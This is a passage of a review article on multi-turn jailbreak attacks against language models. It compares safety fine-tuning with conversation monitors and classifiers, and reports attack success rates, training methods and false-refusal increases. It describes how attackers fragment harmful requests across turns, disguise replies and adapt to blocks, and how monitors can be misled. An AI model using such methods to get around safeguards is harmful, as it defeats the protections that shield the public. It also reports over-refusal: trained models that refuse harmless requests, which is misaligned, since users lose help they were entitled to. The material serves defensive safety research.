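# Safety training and conversation monitors under adaptive multi-turn jailbreak attacks

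## The two safeguards, the attacker, and what it means to fail first

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a large language model to give help its developer meant it to withhold. Developers mainly defend against jailbreaks by training the model to decline harmful requests or, without changing the model, by running a separate program that reads the conversation and blocks harmful content. Multi-turn attacks, which spread a jailbreak over several messages, are especially hard for both defenses to stop because each message may look harmless alone.

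Safety fine-tuning is further training of a model, on examples or rewards, so that the model itself declines harmful requests. No separate step inspects the request, and the same weights produce both refusals and other answers.

A transcript monitor is a separate classifier that reads the conversation so far and can block or stop a reply. It does not change the model it watches, which is called the guarded model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind at Anthropic. One classifier reads the user's input. Another scores the reply token by token (a word or part of one) as the model writes it, and cuts the reply off if the score crosses a threshold. Later designs use an exchange classifier, which judges the reply together with the input that produced it.

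One product can run both safeguards. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) reports that the company has trained the models behind ChatGPT since early 2023 not to give self-harm instructions, and that classifiers automatically block replies that go against that training.

Activation probes have features of both safeguards. A probe is a small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes to produce each word) instead of the text. It works as a monitor because developers train it separately and it can trigger a block without altering the model. But its input comes from inside the guarded model, so further fine-tuning may shift what the probe reads, and a conversation that misleads the model could mislead the probe too. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* takes the more hopeful view that a model's internal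 representations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its final output.

A harmful answer reaches the user only if every active safeguard fails, meaning that the model writes the answer and the monitor lets it through. In a cascade, not every classifier is active on every exchange. A classifier that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to one that uses more, so the second never receives an exchange that the first lets through. Sharma and colleagues use the "swiss-cheese" picture of layered defence, in which every layer has holes and the protection comes from having them in different places. Whether the holes are in different places has to be measured.

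A developer who is choosing between the safeguards, or paying for both, therefore needs to know which one fails first against an attacker who works over many turns and changes tactics in response to what gets blocked. The developer also needs to know whether the two fail on the same attacks or on different ones, in which case each can stop attacks that the other misses. The failure correlation φ measures this overlap. It is the correlation between two yes-or-no variables, one for each safeguard, that record whether it was breached, and it is zero if the safeguards fail independently.

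### One conversation of five turns

Suppose a developer forbids its model to produce a document with four parts, but allows it to supply each part alone because each is ordinary reference material. A user asks for the parts one at a time and then asks the model to join them. The table compares a filter that scores each user message separately with a transcript monitor that scores the whole conversation. The scores are invented and range from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).

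| Turn | What the user asks for | Per-message filter | Guarded model | Transcript monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Part one, as background | Reads message 1; scores 0.1 | Has one ordinary question to answer | Reads message 1; scores 0.1 |
| 2 | Part two | Reads message 2 only; 0.1 | Has the new question and its own earlier answer | Reads both turns; 0.2 |
| 3 | Part three, with an innocent reason | Reads message 3 only; 0.2 | Has three related questions, two already answered | Reads three turns; 0.4 |
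| 4 | Part four | Reads message 4 only; 0.2 | Has all four topics in view, three already answered | Reads four turns; 0.6 |
| 5 | The earlier answers, in order, as one text | Reads an editing request; 0.1 | Has a request to rearrange text it wrote itself | Reads the whole sequence; 0.9 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the filter never fires. The guarded model and the transcript monitor receive the same text at every turn, but their tasks differ. The monitor only has to classify the conversation, while the model has to continue it. The model will refuse at turn five only if its training carries over to requests that are harmful because of earlier turns.

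The monitor's result depends on the threshold the developer sets. At 0.8, it blocks turn five, after the user has all four parts, so it prevents only their assembly. At 0.5, it blocks turn four, but it would also block a student who asked the same four questions for a class and never meant to ask a fifth.

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, formally define this class of conversation. Let y(S) = 1 mean that the conversation S as a whole violates the policy, let g(tᵢ) be a risk score computed from turn i alone, and let G(tᵢ | S₁…ᵢ₋₁) be a score that also uses the earlier turns. The conversation belongs to the class if y(S) = 1, the largest g(tᵢ) stays below the per-turn threshold τ, and some G exists whose largest value reaches the session threshold θ. The last condition requires only that the history contain enough to reveal the risk,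 so any monitor a developer has actually built may still miss it. The five-turn conversation is an example of what Mishra and colleagues call fragmentation. In other types they list, a user rewords a refused request until the model starts to comply, or the conversation's purpose drifts in small steps.

The same gap appears in image generation. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026), a study of image stories generated over several turns, found that checking a single prompt or image was not enough when the hateful intent lay in the sequence. A monitor that read the user's inputs in order had high recall and very few false positives.

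A classifier that reads replies might still catch turn five without any history, because the finished document would be in the reply. But Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that red-teamers got models to disguise their replies, sometimes so thoroughly that nobody could interpret them without the input. This is the main reason Anthropic moved to exchange classifiers.

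### What the attacker knows, learns and can afford

An adaptive attacker changes its attack in response to the defence it faces. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) add that such an attacker spends considerable resources, and they sort attackers by access. A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters and can observe its internal states. A second kind can only send inputs, but receives the model's probabilities for each possible next token along with the text. The most restricted kind sees only the finished output, as users of a hosted chatbot usually do.

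Even that attacker gets feedback. When the guarded model refuses, its wording may show how it interpreted the request. When the monitor blocks a reply, the reply fails to appear or stops partway. After a ban, the attacker loses the account. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* lists attempts to circumvent safeguards among prohibited uses, and says the company revokes access when it detects people trying to use its tools to plan violence. In a multi-turn attack, ordinary replies are also feedback, so the attacker can adapt within a conversation as well as between conversations.

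An attacker's chance of success also depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the example of a 1% chance per attempt, which becomes about 60% over 90 attempts. An adaptive attacker's attempts are not independent, because each draws on the last, so the true chance may rise faster or slower than the formula predicts.

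Researchers disagree about how large a budget to grant the attacker. Nasr and colleagues assume plentiful computing power because they want to know whether a defence works at all. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) aim to measure how hard a safeguard is to break. Their attacker is a novice with less than $30,000, who may give up if getting past the safeguards takes too long. A safeguard could fail the test of Nasr and colleagues and still deter that novice.

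An attacker may want a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed harmful answers to most questions in a domain. Sharma and colleagues focus on these because a non-expert attempting a complex scientific process would need many reliable answers rather than one lucky one.

### Success rates, and when they can be compared

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain a harmful answer under a stated grading rule. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses or the monitor blocks. The two rates need to be read together because a monitor that blocks everything has an attack success rate of zero. Red-teaming means authorised attempts to break a safeguard in order to measure how well it works. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of red-teaming, nobody found a universal jailbreak against Sharma and colleagues' first prototype, but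 it had a much higher refusal rate than their later version, which raised the refusal rate on Anthropic's production traffic by 0.38 percentage points. By January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues had a system that flagged 0.05% of production traffic.

A monitor has a threshold, so testers can hold its false refusal rate fixed while they compare designs. Cunningham and colleagues set several of their monitors to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Safety fine-tuning has no comparably simple setting, so it is harder to compare the two safeguards fairly.

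Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out two conditions for comparing success rates: the rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and each must be a valid measurement of its quantity. They criticize a published comparison of two attacks on the same Llama 2 model, with reported success rates of 89% and 31%. For the 89% figure, a request counted as broken if any of 392 sampled replies succeeded, while the 31% figure was based on one reply per request. If each reply had a 1% chance of success, 392 independent replies would include at least one success 98% of the time.

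Stopping rules cause the same problem. Suppose an attacker pursues one request through ten conversations and succeeds only in the last. A tester who counts requests and stops at the first success records one success out of one, while a tester who counts conversations records one out of ten. Turn limits matter just as much, because with a four-turn limit, the five-turn conversation above would count as a failed attack on the same safeguards.

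The choice of grader can change the figures even more. Nguyen and colleagues ran attacks on three small open-weight models and graded the replies in several ways. Translating requests into less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time if any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, and 2.7% of the time when a language model judged whether the reply was specific and convincing. For one of the models, 31 of the 50 selected replies merely translated the request back into English. The study used only 50 requests and did not repeat its runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but that hardly affects a gap this large.

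A comparison of two systems can mislead even if the grader is equally accurate on both. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α), where TPR is the share of real successes the grader recognises and FPR is the share of failures it mistakes for successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems whose true rate is 0.5 and a grader that is 80% accurate on each. The grader has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on one system, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the other, so the measured rates are 0.46 and 0.60. The same problem could affect a comparison between safeguards, because a hedged half-answer from a fine-tuned model and a reply cut short by a monitor are different kinds of text, and there is little reason to expect one grader to make the same errors on both.

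Comparing multi-turn attacks requires matching many test conditions. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, decline to compare published multi-turn success rates because the studies differ in their harmful requests, turn limits, model versions, graders and stopping rules. They ask testers to state, among other things, whether the conversation resets between trials and whether success means one harmful reply or a completed harmful task.

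Sharma and colleagues ran the same kind of automated jailbreak test with and without their classifiers, and refusals rose from 14% without them to over 95% with them. This is good evidence that the monitor added protection against those attacks. However, the test compared one safeguard with both together, and the attacks did not adapt to the classifiers during the test.

### Three meanings of "fails first"

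In the plainest sense, the safeguard that fails first is the one attackers breach in a larger share of attempts. It can also mean the one that takes less effort to breach, measured in the hours, queries or money an attacker spends. Clymer and colleagues propose measuring effort as a curve of time spent against harmful requests fulfilled. They also convert bans into time. The tester tells red-teamers when they would have lost an account and adds the estimated time needed to replace it to their total.

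Two safeguards can have the same rate of vulnerabilities per query but differ in how long attackers take to find them. Cunningham and colleagues counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that answered more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Their exchange classifier had two in 226,000 queries and their cascade had five in 569,000, about 0.009 per thousand queries in both cases. Yet the cascade's vulnerabilities took 33 hours to find on average, less than the exchange classifier's. This difference in hours is weak evidence about the designs, because it rests on only two vulnerabilities in one and five in the other, and the two rounds used different questions and payments.

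The last meaning of failing first is to stop helping earliest as a conversation grows longer. OpenAI said in August 2025 that its safeguards can be less reliable in long interactions, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, a model correctly points to a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, gives an answer it should have withheld. OpenAI also acknowledged that its classifiers sometimes underestimate the severity of a message, but it did not link that error to conversation length. Its statement about training is therefore not evidence that monitors keep working for longer.

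The decline may not be permanent. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training the model to use earlier turns to interpret a request. In long test conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. The tests simulated high-risk conversations about distress and violence. An attacker who adapts to each refusal is a different kind of user from those simulated, and may be harder to respond to safely.

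## Training a model to refuse across many turns, and tests on attacks it was not trained on

A model that refuses a direct harmful request may still answer it after a few turns of harmless-looking conversation. *MUSE* (Yan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured this gap on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Llama-3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, gave harmful answers to 0.5% of the requests when asked directly and to 44.5% after an automated attack of up to five turns. For Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from Alibaba, the figures were 4.5% and 78.5%. Some studies, such as *TRACE* (2026), still train on single requests and test whether the refusals carry over to conversations. Others include whole attack conversations in the safety fine-tuning.

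### From an attack dialogue to a training loss

Training starts with attack dialogues, which a program usually writes. Yan and colleagues have one language model play the user. They plan the conversation with Monte Carlo tree search, an algorithm that tries many continuations and returns to the promising ones. After each turn, they put the original harmful question to the target model, and GPT-4o scores the reply from 1 (very unsafe) to 10 (very safe). A score below 5 counts as a successful attack.

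The developer must then choose the turn at which the model should change course. The harmful reply at the end is the obvious place, but by then the model may have supplied most of the material. Yan and colleagues therefore train on some earlier turns as well. For each turn, the search records N, the number of simulated conversations that passed through it, and Q, the number of those that ended in a successful attack. If Q/N exceeds a threshold τ, the turn counts as high-risk, even if the reply at that point was harmless. (Their appendix sets τ to 5. Since Q/N cannot exceed 1, it is unclear what cut-off they applied.)

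Next, a model writes the preferred reply. Its prompt contains the conversation, the harmful question behind it, and an instruction to write a safer answer to the latest message. Each training example then consists of a dialogue history c, the original reply y⁻ and the safer reply y⁺.

Supervised fine-tuning would use only the safer reply and minimise −log π(y⁺ | c), where π(y | c) is the probability that the model gives reply y after history c. Preference optimisation uses both replies. The MUSE defence, called MUSE-D, applies a common form of it, direct preference optimisation (DPO), at each selected turn:

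L = −E log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | c) / π₀(y⁺ | c)] − β log [π(y⁻ | c) / π₀(y⁻ | c)] )

π is the model in training and π₀ is a frozen copy from before training, so each ratio measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of a reply. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, β sets how strongly the loss responds to that difference, and E is the average over examples. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the safer reply and halves that of the unsafe one, the loss falls to about 0.45 at β = 0.4, the value Yan and colleagues use.

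Every term depends on c, so the model can learn to decline a request at the end of a suspicious sequence and still answer the same message in a new conversation. But the loss does not reward it for answering, because all the examples come from attacks and no term covers harmless conversations. Training on high-risk turns adds to the problem, since a harmless user might send the same message. In the five-turn conversation from the previous section, the student who asks about all four parts would also get the more guarded reply.

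Yan and colleagues do not report a false refusal rate. Scores on mathematics and knowledge tests hardly changed, but Llama-3-8B's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point measure of conversation quality, fell from 7.14 to 6.71. That drop could be due to extra caution or to other changes in the replies.

*X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler training method. Its attack system writes several plans for each harmful request, carries them out in conversations, scores every reply and rewrites a message when the score drops. Rahman, Jiang and colleagues used this system to build XGuard-Train, a dataset of 30,000 conversations, averaging 5.1 turns, based on 10,000 harmful requests in 13 risk categories. Where an attack succeeded, they replaced the harmful reply with a refusal and kept the earlier turns unchanged. They then ran supervised fine-tuning on 14,000 of these conversations,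 mixed with ordinary instruction data.

It is unclear whether training on earlier turns helps. In the MUSE experiments, MUSE-D, which trains on earlier turns, beat standard DPO in nearly every comparison. The gap was clearest on Qwen2.5-7B, where ActorAttack succeeded 14.5% of the time against MUSE-D and 38.5% against DPO. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShallowDefend*, later trained models with both methods on a different set of attacks. Averaged over five test sets, attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 32.8% of the time against MUSE-D and 30.6% against DPO. On Qwen3-8B, the rates were 14.3% against MUSE-D and 19.8% against DPO. The *ShallowDefend* team was comparing MUSE-D with its own method, so it had less reason to tune MUSE-D well. Even so, MUSE-D's advantage over DPO seems to depend on the model and the data.

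### Attacks from training and attacks from elsewhere

The table gives attack success rates before and after training, both for an attack type used in training and for types that were not. False refusal rates come from XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. SafeMTData is an older dataset built with ActorAttack, and MHJ is a collection of jailbreak conversations written by human red-teamers. The studies used different graders and numbers of attempts, so only figures within a row are comparable.

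| Training | Model | Attack type used in training | Other attack types | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE-D | Llama-3-8B | MUSE's own attack: 36.0% → 1.5% | ActorAttack: 14.0% → 1.0%; translated requests: 80.0% → 42.5% | None reported |
| SafeMTData | Llama-3-8B | ActorAttack: 79.0% → 21.4% | Crescendo: 60.0% → 12.0%; X-Teaming: 85.5% → 91.8% | No separate figure |
| XGuard-Train | Qwen2.5-7B | X-Teaming: 79.2% → 40.9% | ActorAttack: 21.4% → 18.2% | No separate figure |
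| ShallowDefend, rewarded by a classifier | Llama-3.1-8B | Five attack families: 45.5% → 3.1% | MHJ: 62.0% → 28.9% | 10.0% → 21.6% |
| ShallowDefend, rewarded by a rule | Qwen3-8B | Five attack families: 50.8% → 2.9% | MHJ: 77.7% → 24.8% | 7.2% → 26.4% |

Training on SafeMTData gave the most uneven protection. It cut the success of ActorAttack by nearly three quarters and also worked against Crescendo, a different attack that escalates gradually, but it gave no protection against X-Teaming. However, Rahman and colleagues had chosen X-Teaming's settings, such as the number of plans and turns, by testing them on a model trained with SafeMTData. Because the attack was tuned to this defence, its 91.8% success rate is a better guide to what a determined attacker could achieve than to how far the training generalises.

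The results for XGuard-Train are similar. On Qwen2.5-7B, it roughly halved the success rate of X-Teaming, the attack used to generate it, but barely changed that of ActorAttack. SafeMTData cut ActorAttack's success rate to 8.8% but left X-Teaming's at 77.4%. On Llama-3.1-8B, XGuard-Train also reduced ActorAttack's success rate, from 44.0% to 18.9%, so some of the protection transfers. *ReSI* (2026) reports a similar contrast for a safety-training method labelled A3, with an attack success rate of 0.50% on HarmBench and 64.15% under X-Teaming.

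Rahman and colleagues give two success rates for X-Teaming against the Llama-3.1-8B model trained on XGuard-Train, 22.6% in the text and 52.2% in the results table. According to a note with the table, the higher rate comes from a larger attack budget of 50 plans and ten turns. If the lower rate comes from the standard budget, which is not stated in the paper, the extra attempts more than doubled the attacker's success against the same model. The 80.5% rate for the model trained without safety data has no note about its attack budget, so it is unclear whether either rate can be fairly compared with it.

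In the MUSE experiments, ActorAttack was new to the model but similar to the attack it had seen in training, since both approach the harmful question through related, harmless topics. Attacks of another kind were harder to stop. After training, Llama-3-8B still gave harmful answers to 42.5% of requests translated into other languages. For requests written as code, the rate went from 27.5% before training to 26.0% after. On Qwen2.5-7B, training did not reduce the success rate of translation attacks, which was 75.5%. Nguyen and colleagues found that the measured success of translation attacks depends heavily on the grader, so the absolute rates for translation may be too high.

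Yan and colleagues also label two of their tests out-of-distribution, but they use the term for a change of model. They generated the training dialogues by attacking Llama-3-8B, then trained Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B on them. Afterwards, MUSE's own attack succeeded on 1.5% of requests to Llama-3-8B, 5.5% to Llama-3-70B and 47.5% to Qwen2.5-7B. A developer probably has to generate new attacks for each model it trains.

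Ma and colleagues trained on five families of multi-turn attack and tested on three benchmarks they describe as using unseen mechanisms. The training and test data are less separate than this description suggests, because they credit two of the five attack families to the paper that introduced MHJ, one of the three benchmarks. Another benchmark, MultiBreak, took some of its harmful requests from AdvBench, which also supplied their training requests. MHJ was still the hardest test for nearly every method they compared. Against X-Boundary, a method that trains a model to keep its internal representations of harmful and harmless requests apart, attacks succeeded 2.1% of the time on AdvBench requests and 48.0% of the time on MHJ.

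All these tests replay fixed scripts, so the next user message is the same whether the model has just answered or refused. Ma and colleagues list adaptive attackers as an open limitation.

Training raised false refusals considerably wherever they were measured. Ma and colleagues' training doubled the rate on XSTest for Llama-3.1-8B and more than tripled it for Qwen3-8B. On a second set of harmless but suspicious-looking requests, Qwen3-8B's refusal rate rose from 15.6% to 56.8%. Both sets consist of borderline cases, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary traffic and cannot be compared with the 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals that Anthropic measured for its classifiers in production. Rahman and colleagues report an XSTest error score among their attack results, but it does not isolate false refusals. Their results also suggest that safety training may reduce mathematical ability.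 Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on school mathematics problems was 70% without safety data, 63% with XGuard-Train and 33% with SafeMTData.

### Training the attacker and the defender against each other

A fixed dataset contains only the attacks that someone thought to generate. A developer can instead alternate between training an attacking model and a defending model, so that each trains against the other's latest version. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) do this in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model in training writes a group of outputs for the same task, and an output with reward r gets an advantage A = (r − mean)/(standard deviation), where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Training then makes the above-average outputs more likely. The attacker earns reward when the defender's reply serves the harmful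 goal. The defender earns reward when its reply does not serve that goal and, on harmless requests, when its answer is detailed and relevant, so it cannot do well by refusing everything.

Bullwinkel and colleagues trained attackers to work over as many as five turns, reading each reply before writing the next message. One attacker succeeded on 82% to 92.5% of requests to three models it had not been trained against. But the defenders they report were trained only against single-prompt attacks. For the best of these, a Qwen2.5-7B model, training cut attack success on HarmBench from 18.8% to 4.7%. On a collection of "do anything now" prompts, which differ in style from the attacker's, success fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the defender was unprepared for other framings because the attacker had settled on a narrow set during training. False refusals rose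 from 4.4% to 6.4% on XSTest, and from 0.8% to 11.2% on a second set of harmless prompts.

In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) use "multi-turn" to mean multiple rounds of training, not turns of a conversation. In each update, the attacker rewrites one request and the defender gives one reply. They use 15,000 harmful and 15,000 harmless requests. They prove that the defender never replies unsafely at the game's equilibrium, provided it always has a safe fallback such as refusing. The proof assumes the defender gives its best possible reply to every conceivable prompt, which training can only approximate.

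*Not All Turns Matter* (2026) trains an attacker over several turns, but against a fixed target. These studies either train an attacker in full conversations or train attacker and defender together on single exchanges. None of them trains both together in full conversations, and it is an open question whether a defender trained that way would cope better with an adaptive attacker.

If a developer trained a model using a classifier's verdicts as the reward and then used the same classifier to monitor transcripts, an attack that the classifier misjudges could get past both the model and the monitor. Wen and colleagues use this kind of reward, with verdicts from Qwen3Guard, an open safety classifier. Ma and colleagues also note that a judge's errors enter the training through the reward. One version of their method avoids this with a rule that checks the model's stated decision against the known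 nature of the conversation.

### How resistance changes with the number of turns

*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 10,389 scripted attack conversations, each two to six turns long, covering 2,665 harmful aims. On the first attempt, the attacks succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B 68.2% of the time according to one automated grader and 63.0% according to another. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model from OpenAI, they succeeded 74.8% and 80.4% of the time. In a smaller test with 880 new conversations, GPT-5 gave harmful replies to 32.4% or 54.9%, depending on the grader. GPT-5, the strongest model tested, is no longer current, so the benchmark does not yet show how the newest models fare.

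The gap between the graders matters here too. When people checked a sample of replies, the GPT-based grader agreed with them on 91.3% of GPT-4.1-mini's replies but only 13.4% of those from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Song and colleagues report no such check for GPT-5.

They found that the advantage of multi-turn attacks over single prompts grew with the number of turns. In one category of harm that had seemed fairly safe with single prompts, six-turn conversations raised the attack success rate by 44.8 percentage points. These results are less reliable because a different program wrote the single prompts, and the benchmark keeps only conversations that had already worked against several models. Their test on 50 new harmful requests is a fairer comparison. Against Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate was 8.0% for the original single prompts, 20.8% for two to six turns and 14.8% for seven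 to ten. Against Qwen3-8B, the rates were 8.0%, 14.8% and 16.8%. Attacks with several turns succeeded more often than single prompts against both models, but the evidence that still longer conversations raise the success rate further is weak.

Rahman and colleagues provide more direct evidence on a model with multi-turn safety training. They used X-Teaming to attack the Llama-3-8B model trained on SafeMTData and varied the maximum number of turns. The attack succeeded on 19.5% of requests with a maximum of two turns, 92.7% with eight, and 87.8% with ten. All the percentages are multiples of 1/41, so the test probably used 41 requests. With so few, the small drop from eight to ten turns could be chance, but the rise from two to eight is far too large to be.

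This looks like safety training that stops working as a conversation grows, but a longer limit also gives the attacker more messages to try and more replies to learn from. To separate the two effects, a tester could add harmless turns to conversations while keeping the number of attack messages fixed. Yan and colleagues found that the success of their attack levelled off between three and five turns, which suggests that length alone does not keep weakening the model's refusals.

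### Why the first few words of a reply matter

One explanation for these failures starts from where safety training changes a model's output. Ma and colleagues draw on a 2024 paper by Qi and colleagues, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. It found that a safety-trained model differs from the model it started as almost exclusively in the first few tokens of a reply. A standard measure of such differences is the Kullback–Leibler divergence at token position k:

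Dₖ = Σᵥ p(v) log [p(v) / b(v)]

Here p(v) is the probability that the safety-trained model gives to v as the next token, and b(v) is the probability from the original model, given the same conversation and the same first k − 1 tokens of the reply. The sum runs over every possible token, and Dₖ is zero if the two models make identical predictions. According to Qi and colleagues, Dₖ is large at the start of the reply and small soon afterwards. In effect, the safety-trained model has learned to open with a refusal, but if the reply opens in some other way, it continues much as the original model would have.

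That would be a serious weakness late in a conversation. By turn five of the earlier example, the model has given four cooperative answers, and the natural way to begin its next reply is to present the joined text. If the safety training acts mainly on the opening words, it has only a few tokens to counteract the whole preceding conversation, and little influence after that. Ma and colleagues think this is how multi-turn attacks succeed.

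Their evidence shows that early tokens steer what follows, which is part of this account. They trained models to state a decision before each reply, and overwriting that decision could make the reply either safer or less safe. This does not establish that a refusing start becomes less likely with each cooperative turn. Measuring the probability of a refusing start at each turn would test that.

As a remedy, Qi and colleagues proposed training the model on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, so that it can still refuse after a bad start. Ma and colleagues instead let the early tokens determine the rest of the reply, and change what the model writes in those tokens.

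### Training a model to reason before it answers

In Ma and colleagues' method, the model begins each turn with a short assessment of what the user wants and whether helping could cause real harm. It then writes a decision to comply or refuse, then the reply. In one version, a classifier judges the final reply, and the model can also choose to redirect the user safely. The other version uses the rule mentioned above, which rewards "refuse" in conversations built from harmful requests and "comply" in harmless ones. Both versions reward only the last turn, where the attack asks for the harmful content. When Ma and colleagues spread the reward over all the turns, the model became less safe but refused fewer harmless requests.

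On Llama-3.1-8B, most of the improvement came from training rather than from the assess-and-decide format. Averaged over the five test sets, attacks succeeded 40.1% of the time against the original model. Instructions to assess and decide, without any training, lowered this to 33.7% in the two-option version and only to 39.5% in the version with redirection. Training lowered the rates to 9.6% with two options and 7.1% with redirection. On Qwen3-8B, the instructions alone accounted for more than half of the improvement, lowering the rate from 53.9% to about 28%. Training then lowered it to 6.6% with two options and 12.4% with redirection.

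The written decision mattered more than the assessment. When Ma and colleagues removed the decision line but kept the assessment, the reward and the data, the trained model did worse on the human-written attacks than the original model with no defence. Removing the assessment reduced safety much less and mainly increased false refusals.

This is only indirect evidence about Deliberative Alignment, a better-known approach that, according to *ReSI*, trains a model to reason explicitly over written safety specifications. Ma and colleagues' models briefly judge intent and do not work through a policy. A written policy could help with borderline requests, where a general sense of harm is too vague, but their experiments do not test that.

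A monitor could also read the model's stated decision and block the reply. But if an attack misleads the model, the monitor could fail too, as an activation probe could.

### The case for building the safeguard into the model

A model trained to refuse can use all its knowledge of language and the subject to decide whether to answer. If it understands an indirect or disguised request well enough to fulfil it, it should often recognise what the request is for. A separate classifier may not, especially if it is much smaller. In Cunningham and colleagues' red-teaming, for example, the guarded model could write disguised replies that others could not always read.

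But a model that recognises harmful intent does not necessarily refuse. The experiment without the decision line shows this, because those models still assessed the user's intent before replying. Training has to teach the model to base its reply on that assessment, and the results on unfamiliar attacks suggest that models often learn to do this only for conversations like those in the training data.

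The other advantage is that a model can answer in part. A monitor typically lets a reply through or stops it, whereas a model could explain the general science to the student in the earlier example and decline to assemble the document. *CHASE* (2026) rewards this kind of answer. Compliance with a harmful request earns 0, any refusal earns at least 0.55, and a well-reasoned refusal that directs the user to safe, constructive information earns a bonus. In principle, caution should then do less harm, because the user still gets something useful.

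The evidence that the option to redirect reduces false refusals is mixed. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, the version with this option had a lower false refusal rate on Qwen3-8B (16.8% against 26.4% on XSTest) but a slightly higher one on Llama-3.1-8B (21.6% against 20.4%). The two versions also used different rewards, so the improvement on Qwen3-8B may have another cause.

Partial answers can also reveal what the refusal was meant to withhold. In one conversation that Song and colleagues reproduce, Qwen3-8B declined to write a fake messaging persona to win votes for a named politician, but then offered a "hypothetical framework" for the same persona with a placeholder for the name. A user in a multi-turn attack can build on an answer like that in the next message.

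## Building a monitor that reads the conversation, and tests on fixed conversations

Sharma and colleagues built a separate monitor partly because, in preliminary experiments, the safety gains from fine-tuning a model on successful attacks did not reliably carry over to other settings, for example from text to code. A separate classifier is also easier to update, because the developer can retrain it for a new kind of misuse without changing the guarded model.

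The classifier needs many labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. Sharma and colleagues have language models write the harmful examples and some of the harmless ones, following a set of rules in plain English. They call the rules a constitution, which gives Constitutional Classifiers their name.

### From written rules to training data

The constitution for chemical weapons lists harmful and harmless topics. The harmful topics include acquiring, producing or dispersing the most tightly controlled chemicals. The harmless topics include school chemistry, common medicines and everyday subjects such as gardening. They also include crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as making a fake ID, so that the classifier learns to react only to chemical weapons. The guarded model's own training therefore has to handle other kinds of misuse.

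A "helpful-only" model, trained to answer without refusing, writes requests on each topic and then harmful and harmless replies to them. Another model removes any accidental refusals. Programs then vary the examples by translating them, rewording them, changing the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) or adding known jailbreak techniques, sometimes several at once. Including synthetic examples based on the harmless list improved robustness by over 40%, probably because a classifier that recognises harmless requests can use a lower threshold without blocking too many of them.

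Some of the training data can come from automated multi-turn attacks. A language model outlines a conversation in stages and then writes out each stage. The pipeline runs the conversation against a target model and checks whether the reply answers the original harmful question. Many apparently successful attacks had drifted from the question, and training on those made the classifiers worse. Sharma and colleagues balance the attacks with a similar number of harmless conversations about the same dangerous topics. The attacks and harmless conversations together generally make up less than 2% of the training examples.

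The automated attacks improved the prototype that red-teamers tested. But Sharma and colleagues left them out of the later chemical-weapons classifiers, because the accompanying harmless conversations were too close to the harmful topics and blurred the distinction. Those later classifiers raised refusals of jailbreak attempts from 14% to over 95% without training on these multi-turn attacks, but that result doesn't show whether a monitor needs such attacks in its training data.

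The classifiers are language models with further training. Sharma and colleagues got better results when they started from a model that had only been pretrained than from one with safety fine-tuning. The safety-tuned model seemed to carry over a broader definition of harm. A monitor built from a model that has only been pretrained does not inherit the guarded model's refusal training. This removes one possible cause of shared mistakes, although the two models may still have learned from much the same text.

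### Predicting a harmful reply before it is complete

An output classifier could wait for the whole reply before judging it, but then the user would have to wait too. Sharma and colleagues instead train it to predict, after each token, whether the complete reply will be harmful. Let t₁…t_T be the tokens of the reply, let y be 1 if the complete reply is harmful and 0 otherwise, and let pₖ be the predicted probability of harm after the first k tokens. The loss is

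L = λ · L_NTP(t₁…t_T) + Σₖ BCE(y, pₖ)

The sum runs over every position from 1 to T. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is −log pₖ for a harmful reply and −log(1 − pₖ) for a harmless one, so it is small when pₖ is close to the correct label and grows quickly as pₖ approaches the wrong one. L_NTP is the next-token prediction loss, which limits overfitting, and λ sets its weight.

Every position gets the label of the whole reply, so the harmless opening of a harmful reply is labeled harmful. If the same harmless sentence opens equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the classifier learns to output pₖ = 0.5 for it, because that value minimizes the loss.

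Sharma and colleagues deal with this partly by changing what pₖ means during training. If zⱼ is the classifier's raw score at position j and σ turns a score into a probability, then

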